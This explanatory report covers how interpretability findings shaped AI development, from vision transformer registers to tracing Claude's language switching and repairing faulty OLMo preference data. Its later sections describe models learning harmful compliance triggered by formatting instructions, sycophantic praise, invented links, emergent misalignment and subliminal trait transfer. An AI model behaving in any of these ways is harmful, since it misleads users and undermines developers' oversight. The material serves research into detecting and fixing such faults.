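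Qiu and colleagues found this change by trial and error, since the broad comparison came first and the inspection then explained why the winner worked. Inspection does have a place in the gate's longer history. Qiu and colleagues name as the closest earlier work a 2023 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, which used gating to remove the extreme activations that make models hard to compress. In slides on attention sinks, Xiangming Gu, a researcher at Google DeepMind and the National University of Singapore, names Qwen3-Next alongside gpt-oss as a model whose design takes sinks into account. But the study's benchmark gains were reason enough for Qwen to adopt the gate, so the case is weak evidence that anyone had to look inside the model.

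A head's ability to do nothing appears to be useful, so these designs replace the sink with another way for a head to do nothing. MIT HAN Lab describes later work by Barbero and colleagues, who found that sinks slow the spread of information between tokens, which keeps the tokens' representations from becoming too similar in a deep model. They found sinks in about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B, a very large Meta model.

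### Register tokens in image models

Similar behavior appeared in image models. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. It also has a class token, which collects information about the whole image. Meta trained DINOv2, a vision transformer, on unlabeled images, and developers use its activations as input for other tasks, such as outlining objects or estimating depth.

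*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) starts from the finding that DINOv2 did well on most tasks but badly with LOST, a method that finds objects by looking for structure in a model's patch activations. The researchers found bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, often on plain background, and traced them to a few tokens with a very large norm (the length of the activation vector). Most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150.

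These tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, about a third of the way through training, and only in the three largest of the six model sizes. To find out what they contained, the researchers trained probes on them:

- A probe could identify a normal patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm patch's position only 22.8% of the time.
- A probe that named the model of car in a photograph from one randomly chosen patch was right 10.8% of the time with normal patches and 85.2% of the time with high-norm patches.

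Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to recognise patches with little useful information and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. This damaged the local detail in those patches. The researchers therefore added a few blank, learned tokens, called registers, for the model to use as storage, and discarded them at the output. Adding registers eliminated the high-norm patches.

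The benefit depended heavily on the task. With registers, DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score for outlining objects and regions rose from 46.6 to 47.9. Its LOST score on one set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4. The LOST score of another model, OpenCLIP, fell from 38.8 to 37.1 even though registers had removed its high-norm tokens, so those tokens don't explain LOST's performance in every case.

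Meta kept four registers in the 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model, from which it made a family of smaller released models. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that patch norms stayed stable throughout training with the registers in place. All four researchers who proposed registers also worked on DINOv3, so the link from finding to product is unusually direct. This is the best-documented deployed change among the transformer cases here.

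A developer could have found registers without measuring any norms. Darcet and colleagues acknowledge that Memory Transformer, a 2020 language model for translation, already had extra tokens of this kind. Trying them in an image model would have produced a small gain on standard benchmarks and a large one with LOST. The inspection gave a reason to try them and explained the poor LOST result, which could have had many causes.

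The same DINOv3 project made another change after examining patch activations. Scores for outlining objects began to fall after about 200,000 training steps, while classification kept improving. When Siméoni and colleagues mapped how similar each patch was to the others, they saw clean maps early in training and noisy ones later, with many unrelated patches looking alike. Norms were stable, so this was a separate fault that registers had not fixed. They added a penalty to the training:

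L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S is the current model's activation for one patch, scaled to length 1, and X_G holds the same for an earlier version of the model. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives the similarity between every pair of patches. The penalty therefore keeps the pattern of similarities close to the earlier, cleaner one, while letting the activations themselves change. Scores for outlining objects improved within 10,000 steps. The falling scores had already revealed the problem, but it took the similarity maps to show what to penalise. But DINOv3 also provides these patch activations to its users as output, so internal and behavioural evidence are harder to separate here than in a chatbot.

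### Whether later work still supports registers

Researchers have since questioned whether registers are the right fix. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a method that finds the neurons responsible for the high-norm tokens and edits their activations. This imitates the effect of registers in existing models that lack them, without retraining.

*Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) compares versions of a large DINOv2 model. Without treatment for high-norm tokens, the model scored 85.3% on ImageNet and 45.7 on ADE20k, a benchmark for outlining objects and regions. With four registers, it scored 85.3% and 45.6. A learned bias in the attention layers did slightly better, at 85.4% and 46.2. These results are much less favourable to registers than the original results on the same two benchmarks. They don't contradict the large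 improvement with LOST, because LOST depends more on clean patch activations than these scores do.

The cause of the high-norm tokens is also in dispute. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (November 2026) reports that in the largest DINOv2 model, certain patches begin to attend heavily to the class token around layer 12, and their norms rise sharply only several layers later. When the researchers progressively reduced this attention, the average norm of the affected patches fell from 478 to 53, while that of other patches fell by 16% or less. This suggests that the problem starts with how the model mixes local and global information, and that registers address a later effect of it.

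Such studies can define outliers differently, which makes their results harder to compare. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers, so every model has some, even one whose norms are all similar. Darcet and colleagues instead chose their cutoff from a visible gap between two groups of norms.

### Induction heads and Mamba

A broader claim about architecture comes from Orgad and colleagues, who write that the discovery of induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If a story introduces "Professor Okafor" and later reaches the word "Professor" again, the head raises the probability of "Okafor". It works together with a head in an earlier layer:

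1. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Okafor" carries the information that it followed "Professor".
2. At the second "Professor", the induction head searches for a token that carries this record and finds "Okafor".
3. It copies "Okafor" into the prediction.

Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in 2021 and argued in 2022 that they account for much of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

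Mamba belongs to a family called state-space models, which read tokens in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. In simplified form, the summary h changes with each new token x:

h_t = A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t

Older versions use the same A and B for every token, so the model can't selectively retain some tokens and not others. In Mamba, the corresponding quantities depend on the current token, which makes the updates selective.

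The papers on these models give the claim some support. The 2022 paper that introduced H3, a predecessor of Mamba, compared state-space models with transformers on a small artificial task modelled on induction heads and a related memory task. Earlier state-space models did poorly on both, and the researchers designed H3 to close the gap. In the 2023 Mamba paper, Albert Gu and Tri Dao used an induction-head task as one of two examples to motivate selective updates and cited Anthropic's work on induction heads.

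However, both design teams could see the weakness without looking inside their own models. Anthropic's finding about the internals of transformers had become a behavioural test, which the older state-space models failed. The other example in the Mamba paper was a version of a copying task that researchers had long used to test memory in neural networks. In Gu and Dao's version, the model must remember some tokens and ignore the ones scattered between them, which calls for updates that depend on the token. Induction heads helped shape the tests that guided both designs, but the copying task alone could have led to Mamba's selective updates, so Orgad and colleagues' phrase "directly influencing" overstates the role of induction heads in that change.

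## Tracing Claude's language switching to faulty training data

While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or other languages. Outside customers who tested early versions also reported occasional switching, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its February safety report on the model. The cause was harder to spot than the switching itself, because the prompts were entirely in English.

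### A Russian reply to an English message

In one example, a user in despair wrote at 3 a.m. about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" is an obvious possible cause. To find out what the model had inferred and when, researchers used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the activation at each token. At "next", the sixth word of the message, the description included "the text opens with Russian", and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for Russia also became active. At "sitting", the description mentioned "broken English, likely translated from Russian".

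A language model's activation at one token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "vodka", which comes later in the message, can't explain what the researchers saw at "next". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) also reports a check that needed only the model's outputs. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. It didn't need the most obvious cue, though the rest of the message may have contained weaker ones.

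The researchers then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They generated descriptions throughout each transcript and counted mentions of each language. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Random mentions of foreign languages would not have produced this pattern. But all five transcripts ended in a switch, so the counts don't show how often the model represented the user as a foreign speaker and still replied in English.

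### The faulty pairs

The early and persistent signs of a foreign language made the researchers suspect the data for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. Suppose someone translates a set of Russian prompts into English but leaves the replies in Russian. To predict those replies, a model has to infer each prompt's original language, and the only evidence is traces in the English, such as odd phrasing. Training on these pairs would teach the model to guess a user's native language and answer in it.

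Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training data that matched this description, and they write that it "corroborated" their hypothesis. Anthropic's summary of the work goes further, referring to training data that "caused" the switching. Neither account reports retraining the model without the faulty pairs to see whether the switching stopped, which would be a direct test. Both also omit the number of faulty pairs and how the researchers searched for them.

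Anthropic doesn't say in the system card, the paper or the summary that it removed or repaired the data. The system card attributes the switching to "earlier versions", which suggests that the released model did it less, but it gives no rates and doesn't mention faulty data. The researchers may have found the pairs after the release, in which case the discovery could have helped only later models. Anthropic probably removed or repaired the pairs once it knew about them, since it had little reason to keep them. With no documented change, the case counts as an assessment input because internal evidence only informed a diagnosis.

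### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA's two models both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer writes the descriptions, and the activation reconstructor rebuilds activations from them. One round trip works as follows:

1. Run the original model on some text, record the activation h at one token in a chosen layer, and scale it to length 1. For Opus 4.6, this layer was usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
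2. Give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation, with h, suitably rescaled, in place of one token. The verbalizer writes a description z without seeing the original text.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the chosen one. It outputs an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the two activations:

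L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

To make this error easier to interpret, the researchers convert it to the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that always predicted the average would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If predicting the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Untrained copies can't do this task. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer as input. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the activations at the cuts, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the lists. This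 usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the ones that let the reconstructor recover the activation most accurately. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from its warm-start behaviour, which keeps the text fluent. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

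This training rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not a person can understand it, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

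The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model used. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", altered related words to match, and ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two results, scaled relative to the size of the model's activation, as a steering vector. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

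### Activation oracles

The system card calls the tool an activation oracle, but that term usually means a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, as in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). A researcher inserts the activations into a prompt and adds a question, such as whether a statement is true. The training questions have known answers because they concern the text or instructions that produced the activations. The oracles also learn to predict the words just before or after the point where the activations were recorded.

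These oracles can sometimes recover information that is absent from the text. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

Anthropic writes in the system card that its version of the tool produced 256 tokens of free text about each activation rather than learning to answer specific questions, and promises to explain the training in later work. The May 2026 paper, where the tool is named NLA, reports the same Russian example and the same five languages, and states that the investigation began during the audit before the model's release. Both documents therefore describe the same investigation, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. In the same audit, the researchers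 also used NLA to study evaluation awareness and a misreported tool result.

Free descriptions had an advantage here over oracles that answer questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that nobody would have known what to ask about the Russian reply, and that an oracle asked directly whether the user was Russian might guess yes. When they trained their own question-answering oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked to explain an answer about bypassing electronic locks, invented a reason involving memorable brand names.

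### Invented details

One NLA description of the carrot couplet contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention.

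True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. All of these tests concern claims about the input text. The language-switching case depends on claims about what a model is inferring, which are harder to check.

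A description can also be false and still allow an accurate reconstruction. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tests NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after changing the guesses used in the warm start. An NLA that started from entirely implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as accurately as one that started from plausible statements, even though 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. The believable tone of Anthropic's descriptions may therefore come largely from the guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 supplied.

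*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and then answers from that text. An NLA could do something similar. The user's message was only six words long at "next", so the verbalizer might have recovered those words and made its own guess about the writer. The risk is greater here because the verbalizer began as an early version of Opus 4.6, which may have learned the same habit from the same faulty data.

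The SAE feature for Russia helps to rule this out. An SAE calculates its features from the activation in a simple way and has little capacity to add a guess, so its agreement with the description at "next" is good evidence that the model itself had already represented Russia. Anthropic reports such a feature only for the Russian example, so the evidence for the other four languages depends more on the NLA. But NLA claims have proved most reliable when they describe broad themes that recur across many tokens, and the claim that the model suspected a particular foreign language is of this kind, although the literal statement that the English message "opens with Russian" was false.

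### A wrong answer in the training rewards

The paper's appendix describes a second case, in which Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated one answer and wrote another. On a geometry problem, its written reasoning arrived at 24 several times, but it kept writing 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident", and then gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing and found it by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 review summaries of several hundred thousand training transcripts.

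During reinforcement learning on such problems, a model earns a reward when its answer matches the stored answer. Here the correct answer was 24, but the stored answer was 48, so training had rewarded the wrong number. According to the system card, answer thrashing often occurred on problems with this kind of error.

Evidence from inside the model suggested that it had memorised the wrong answer. An attribution graph traced the "48" to a feature for saying 48, which was already active while the model read the problem. A description of an activation from the problem statement included the words "the standard answer is 48". A later arithmetic slip would not explain why the number appeared so early.

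Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present this as another case in which NLAs helped trace a behaviour to its origin in training data. But they write that they suspected memorised wrong answers before using the NLA, so the tool supported an existing hypothesis. An engineer could have confirmed the faulty answer by solving the problem and looking up the stored solution. To find more errors of this kind, a developer could compare stored answers with those a model's calculations usually reach, and have people review the cases where the two differ.

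Anthropic's accounts of this case don't report that the company corrected the stored answers, so this case also counts as one where the findings informed an assessment of the model. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate of answer thrashing about 70% lower than in Opus 4.6. Corrected answers could explain the drop, but so could other changes between the two models.

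### Whether a text search would have found the pairs

A simple text search would very probably have found the data behind the language switching. Software can identify the language of each prompt and reply and list the pairs that don't match. The model's behaviour alone was enough to suggest this search, because the faulty training pairs also had an English prompt followed by a reply in another language. The list would also include legitimate examples, such as translation requests and language lessons, but an engineer could filter out many of these and read a sample of the rest.

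Several faults could have caused the language switching, and they would have needed different repairs. The model might have associated certain words with certain countries, or its training might have rewarded correct answers in any language. The internal evidence made another explanation stand out. It included a description of English "likely translated from Russian", which was close to the actual fault and gave reason to search for translated prompts. Further edits like the champagne test could have ruled out particular words, but they would not have pointed to translation so directly. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone tried a text search first or how much time the NLA saved.

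An experiment by Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that the saving was large. AI agents read a transcript and judged whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, as replacing "vodka" might have done. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE, but none did better than an agent that saw only the transcript. The task differs from finding the origin of a fault, since the agents received a hypothesis to judge and didn't have to come up with one.

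The NLA also needed much more computation than a text search. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. A finished NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A language check needs so little computation that it can be run on every batch of fine-tuning data before training starts, which could have kept the model from being trained on the faulty pairs.

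## Predicting and repairing the effects of preference data

Faults in preference data are harder to spot than the mismatched prompts and replies behind Claude's language switching. Both answers in a pair may be fluent and on topic, and the fault lies in which one is labeled "better", or in some habit that the better answers happen to share. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned accidental patterns from the separate datasets combined in post-training. One such model rejected true facts when a question came in a particular format.

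Most experiments on this problem use models and data from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes the training data, recipes and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. Outsiders can therefore edit the data, retrain the model and measure what changes.

### How direct preference optimisation works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a second model to predict people's preferences. DPO starts from a model that has finished supervised fine-tuning and keeps a frozen copy of it as a reference. It gives each answer y an implied reward:

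r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and β controls how closely the model must stay to the reference. The loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ(r(accepted) − r(rejected))

One prompt in the preference data for OLMo 2 asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The accepted answer is the poem, and the rejected answer is a refusal. When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so both rewards are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the poem by 5 and lowers that of the refusal by 5. The rewards are then 0.5 and −0.5, and the loss falls to −log σ(1), or 0.313. DPO weights the pair's gradient in proportion to σ(r(rejected) − r(accepted)), which has dropped from 0.5 to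 0.27. Pairs in which the rejected answer still has the higher reward get the most weight.

The loss contains no information about why the poem was better. A model could learn from this pair to write more verse, give longer answers or comply with unkind requests. What it learns depends on what the pair has in common with several hundred thousand other pairs.

### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces an unwanted behavior in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model back to individual preference pairs. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "(no more than 50 words)". The same pattern appeared across 120 prompts from a public collection of chatbot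 conversations, and it was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

They had first noticed the habit in those conversations, because the prompts shared such an odd format. Behaviour was therefore enough to reveal the problem. What remained unknown was which of the 378,000 preference pairs had caused it. To find them, the researchers built a direction in activation space and compared every pair with it:

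1. They had another model, Grok 4, write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 on which OLMo 2 complied only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction attached.
2. For each of these prompts, they ran the answers from before and after DPO through the pre-DPO model, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average.
3. They averaged the 150 differences into one direction, v.
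4. For each training pair, they computed a difference d in the same way, as the accepted answer minus the rejected one.

The score of a pair is the cosine similarity between the two:

score = (v · d) / (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

A score near 1 means the accepted answer differs from the rejected one in the same way OLMo 2's answers changed during DPO. Goodfire calls v a probe, although it is an average rather than a trained classifier. As a check, the researchers added v to the activations of the pre-DPO model. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but only when they came with a formatting instruction, so v had captured this specific habit rather than compliance in general.

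The mocking poem scored 0.58, among the five highest-scoring pairs. The other four rewarded crude or sexual stories about real people or fictional characters. The lowest-scoring pairs, down to −0.63, rewarded refusals, including a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The dataset therefore rewarded both complying with and refusing similar requests. Ai2 had produced the pairs automatically. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the highest-graded answer became the accepted one.

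### Retraining on the edited pairs

The researchers then repeated DPO on edited versions of the data. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs, so that the refusal counted as the better answer, reduced it by 78%. Goodfire takes the second result as a sign that the pairs were systematically mislabelled, but it is weak evidence, because training on 30,000 pairs that favour refusal instead of compliance should make a model refuse more whether or not the original labels were mistakes.

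Removing the pairs had no noticeable effect on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, or on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Swapping labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Goodfire's main text reports that removing the pairs did no harm on this test, but the appendix reports that both edits slightly increased such refusals.

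The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair involving any of four models in the pool. If the 20 models contributed equally, this would remove over a third of the data, compared with 8% for dropping the top 30,000 pairs. Different ranking methods also produced different sets of four models, so the result doesn't firmly establish which models were responsible.

Goodfire compared its probe with a text-only method and a gradient-based method called LESS. For the text-only method, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both answers in each pair, and the researchers ranked the pairs by the difference. LESS estimated how far training on each pair would push the model towards harmful answers. Both methods did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs, but the probe did best when they removed 30,000. Asking GPT-5-mini to consider formatting instructions as well as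 toxicity did not improve the ranking.

Scoring the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30, against $320 for the gradient method and $500 for GPT-5-mini. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. According to Goodfire, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of the 8,000 requests from each of two versions of the model, both with and without the formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini then had to score 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as it did to rate the entire training set. For a single behaviour in a single dataset, the text-only method may well have been cheaper overall.

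### Forecasting what DPO will change

A probe of this kind needs a known behaviour and a model that already has it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find unwanted behaviours that the data would teach before running DPO, without choosing a behaviour to look for. Goodfire calls this approach predictive data debugging. They studied Dolci, the preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs that Ai2 made for OLMo 3.

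The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's supervised examples and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. They grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters, each meant to approximate one concept. The forecast then took four steps:

1. Run both answers of every pair through the model and record which features are active on more than 1% of the tokens.
2. Sort the pairs into 512 groups according to the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring the labels.
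3. For each pair and each feature cluster, count the features active only in the accepted answer, subtract those active only in the rejected answer, and divide by the size of the cluster.
4. Compare the average result inside each group with the average over the rest of the data, and keep the differences that point the same way in both halves of the dataset.

Suppose a cluster about refusing has ten features, and in one pair four of them are active only in the rejected answer and one only in the accepted answer. The pair's value is −0.3. If pairs about weapons average −0.3 and all other pairs average 0, the forecast is that DPO will make the model refuse requests about weapons less often. Comparing with the other pairs corrects for general differences between accepted and rejected answers, such as longer accepted answers, which activate more features of every kind. The second step ignores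 the labels because groups formed using them would reflect the difference being tested, making the test circular.

To check the forecasts, the researchers ran DPO, sampled answers to Dolci prompts from the model before and after, and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in the measured changes across clusters (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which forecasts how answers will change for one kind of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected a lower R² for this version because many of the prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data and may barely affect the model.

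The 0.9 describes shifts in a sparse autoencoder's features on prompts from the training data, not the share of behaviours that the method forecast correctly. Broad changes in formatting and tone may account for much of it. Goodfire argues in *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain-language account of the study, that a language model reading the same data would have to guess what training will teach, whereas Goodfire's method measures this directly. The main experiments don't compare the method with such a model. The method also relies on a language model, GPT-5-mini, to describe the clusters in words.

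### Faults in Dolci

The forecasts led the researchers to several groups of pairs that Ai2 is unlikely to have wanted:

- Some accepted answers complied with harmful requests presented as fiction. One trained model went along with a request about converting a handgun to automatic fire for a "thriller novel", which the pre-DPO model had refused.
- On sensitive topics, accepted answers contained more links. After DPO, the model produced many more links of its own, and nearly all of them were invented.
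- In reply to nonsensical questions about physics, the trained model praised the user, while the earlier version had answered neutrally.
- Some pairs contained details of well-known benchmarks, and training made the model better at naming the test a question came from.
- One group rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

A developer could have found the first fault without the forecasts. Standard safety tests showed that models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO on Dolci, although the tests could not identify the responsible pairs. The physics fault is better evidence for looking inside, because general tests of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users regardless of merit) showed little change. Nobody would have written a test for the fish stories. Someone reading the pairs could have found them, but only by reaching the right few hundred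 out of 260,000.

### Changing what the model learns from a pair

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways of stopping a model from learning an unwanted concept. Data filtering removes whole pairs, or only the tokens that express the concept. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, so that the model ties the trait to the instruction, which developers later leave out. Activation steering applies a steering vector for the concept while the model trains. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward:

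r′ = r − λs

Here s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept, for example from a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature, and λ sets the size of the correction. In DPO, this adds an offset to the difference between the two rewards. Suppose that, at the start of training, the mocking poem's higher score for harmful compliance gives an offset of 1. The offset already accounts for part of the preference, so the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.27 and the model learns less from it.

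The researchers first tested all four methods on a fault they had planted. They rewrote 5% of the training examples to mention goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Each method made these mentions much less frequent. Filtering tokens was less reliable for broader planted traits, such as cheerfulness or overconfidence, because these traits aren't limited to a small set of words.

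Results on Dolci's own faults were mixed. For harmful requests, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals without also increasing refusals of harmless requests. The researchers tested it on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the models kept much of the general improvement from DPO. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit. Steering towards refusal on the accepted answers worked poorly, apparently because the model learned to counteract it, but steering on the rejected answers worked better.

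Formatting was a stricter test, because a text search can count bold type, tables and emojis exactly. Reward shaping and token filtering brought their rates close to pre-DPO levels, but trying to reduce one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Using sparse autoencoder features made the change more specific but smaller.

The narrow faults were the hardest to repair, and the method was better at finding such rare faults than at fixing them. For four of them (the physics flattery, the fan fiction, the invented links and the recognition of benchmarks), the best method reduced the behaviour on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the links. After the researchers removed the fan fiction pairs with a text search, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger set of similar examples in the supervised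 fine-tuning data, which the model had seen before DPO began.

### When removing the responsible examples changes little

Other researchers have found that this problem extends well beyond rare faults. In a 2026 study of OLMo 3, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviours that appear after supervised fine-tuning, including heavy use of bold type, answers that present both sides, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked about 25,000 training documents by their likely contribution to each behaviour, using a probe, activation differences based on Goodfire's method, the gradient-based method EK-FAC, and a language model that read the documents. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model.

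For almost every behaviour, removing the highest-ranked documents worked no better than removing the same number at random. Refusal was the one clear exception. For example, only about 0.2% of the documents combined the word "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing the 10% that ranked highest for this habit didn't make the model say it less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold type either.

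The methods themselves were not the cause. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on bad advice in one area can make a model give malicious answers in others, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. They used each method to choose 6,000 documents to remove:

| How the researchers chose the documents | Risky documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
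|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model reading the text | 5,837 | 0.00% |

All the methods did better than chance here, and the one that used only text did best. The probe's advantage was that it needed far fewer resources.

Rosser and Lee think that most of the seven behaviours were already present before fine-tuning. OLMo 3 goes through a middle stage of training that includes many examples of instructions and reasoning, so its training data already shows how assistants write. They think fine-tuning then mainly makes the model act as an assistant more consistently, which brings out these habits together. One piece of evidence is that a model they fine-tuned only on coding problems still showed most of the behaviours, though it didn't refuse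 any more than before. Adding the highest-ranked refusal documents to the coding data made the refusals appear. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from a version of OLMo 3 that had not been through the middle stage. They have not ruled out that the effect is instead spread thinly over all the fine-tuning data.

The experiment used only 1% of the fine-tuning data and updated only a small set of added weights. The resulting model gave usable assistant answers about half the time, compared with 98% for the released model. Filtering might have more to remove in larger runs.

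These results conflict with Goodfire's less than they first appear to. Goodfire's clearest successes were with refusal, which is also the behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter. When Bhalla and colleagues reduced bold type, they were trying to undo the increase from DPO and return to the level after supervised fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee were trying to remove the habit that fine-tuning itself brings out. Editing the data for one stage of training can apparently undo what that stage added, but it does little about habits the model already had.

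Models can pass some traits to each other through data that has no visible connection to those traits, which researchers call subliminal learning. Reading the text offers little help in filtering out such data. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested whether gradient-based methods, which use a model's internals, would do better, and found them unreliable. Removing individual tokens worked much better than removing whole examples.

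### Tracing behaviour to a concept

Another weakness of gradient-based methods is that they usually explain a single answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model recommends a weapon for revenge and also mentions identity checks and privacy laws. A standard method linked the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, but the researchers wanted to know which data had made the model malicious.

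The standard method, the influence function, estimates how a slightly higher weight on training example z would change some quantity. Apart from its sign, the estimate is:

I(z) = gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training loss on the example, which shows how the example would move the model's weights. H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the loss, and g is the gradient of the quantity of interest, normally the loss on one chosen answer. Kowal and colleagues replace that loss with v · a, the strength of the model's activation a along a concept direction v, such as a probe for malice.

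This is as slow as the original, but dropping the curvature and other terms gives two shortcuts. The first scores a training example by v · (a_train − a_own), where a_train comes from the reply in the training data and a_own from the reply the model would write itself. Earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, had used the same score to filter data. The second shortcut keeps only v · a_train. On 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, the first shortcut 142 and the second 57.

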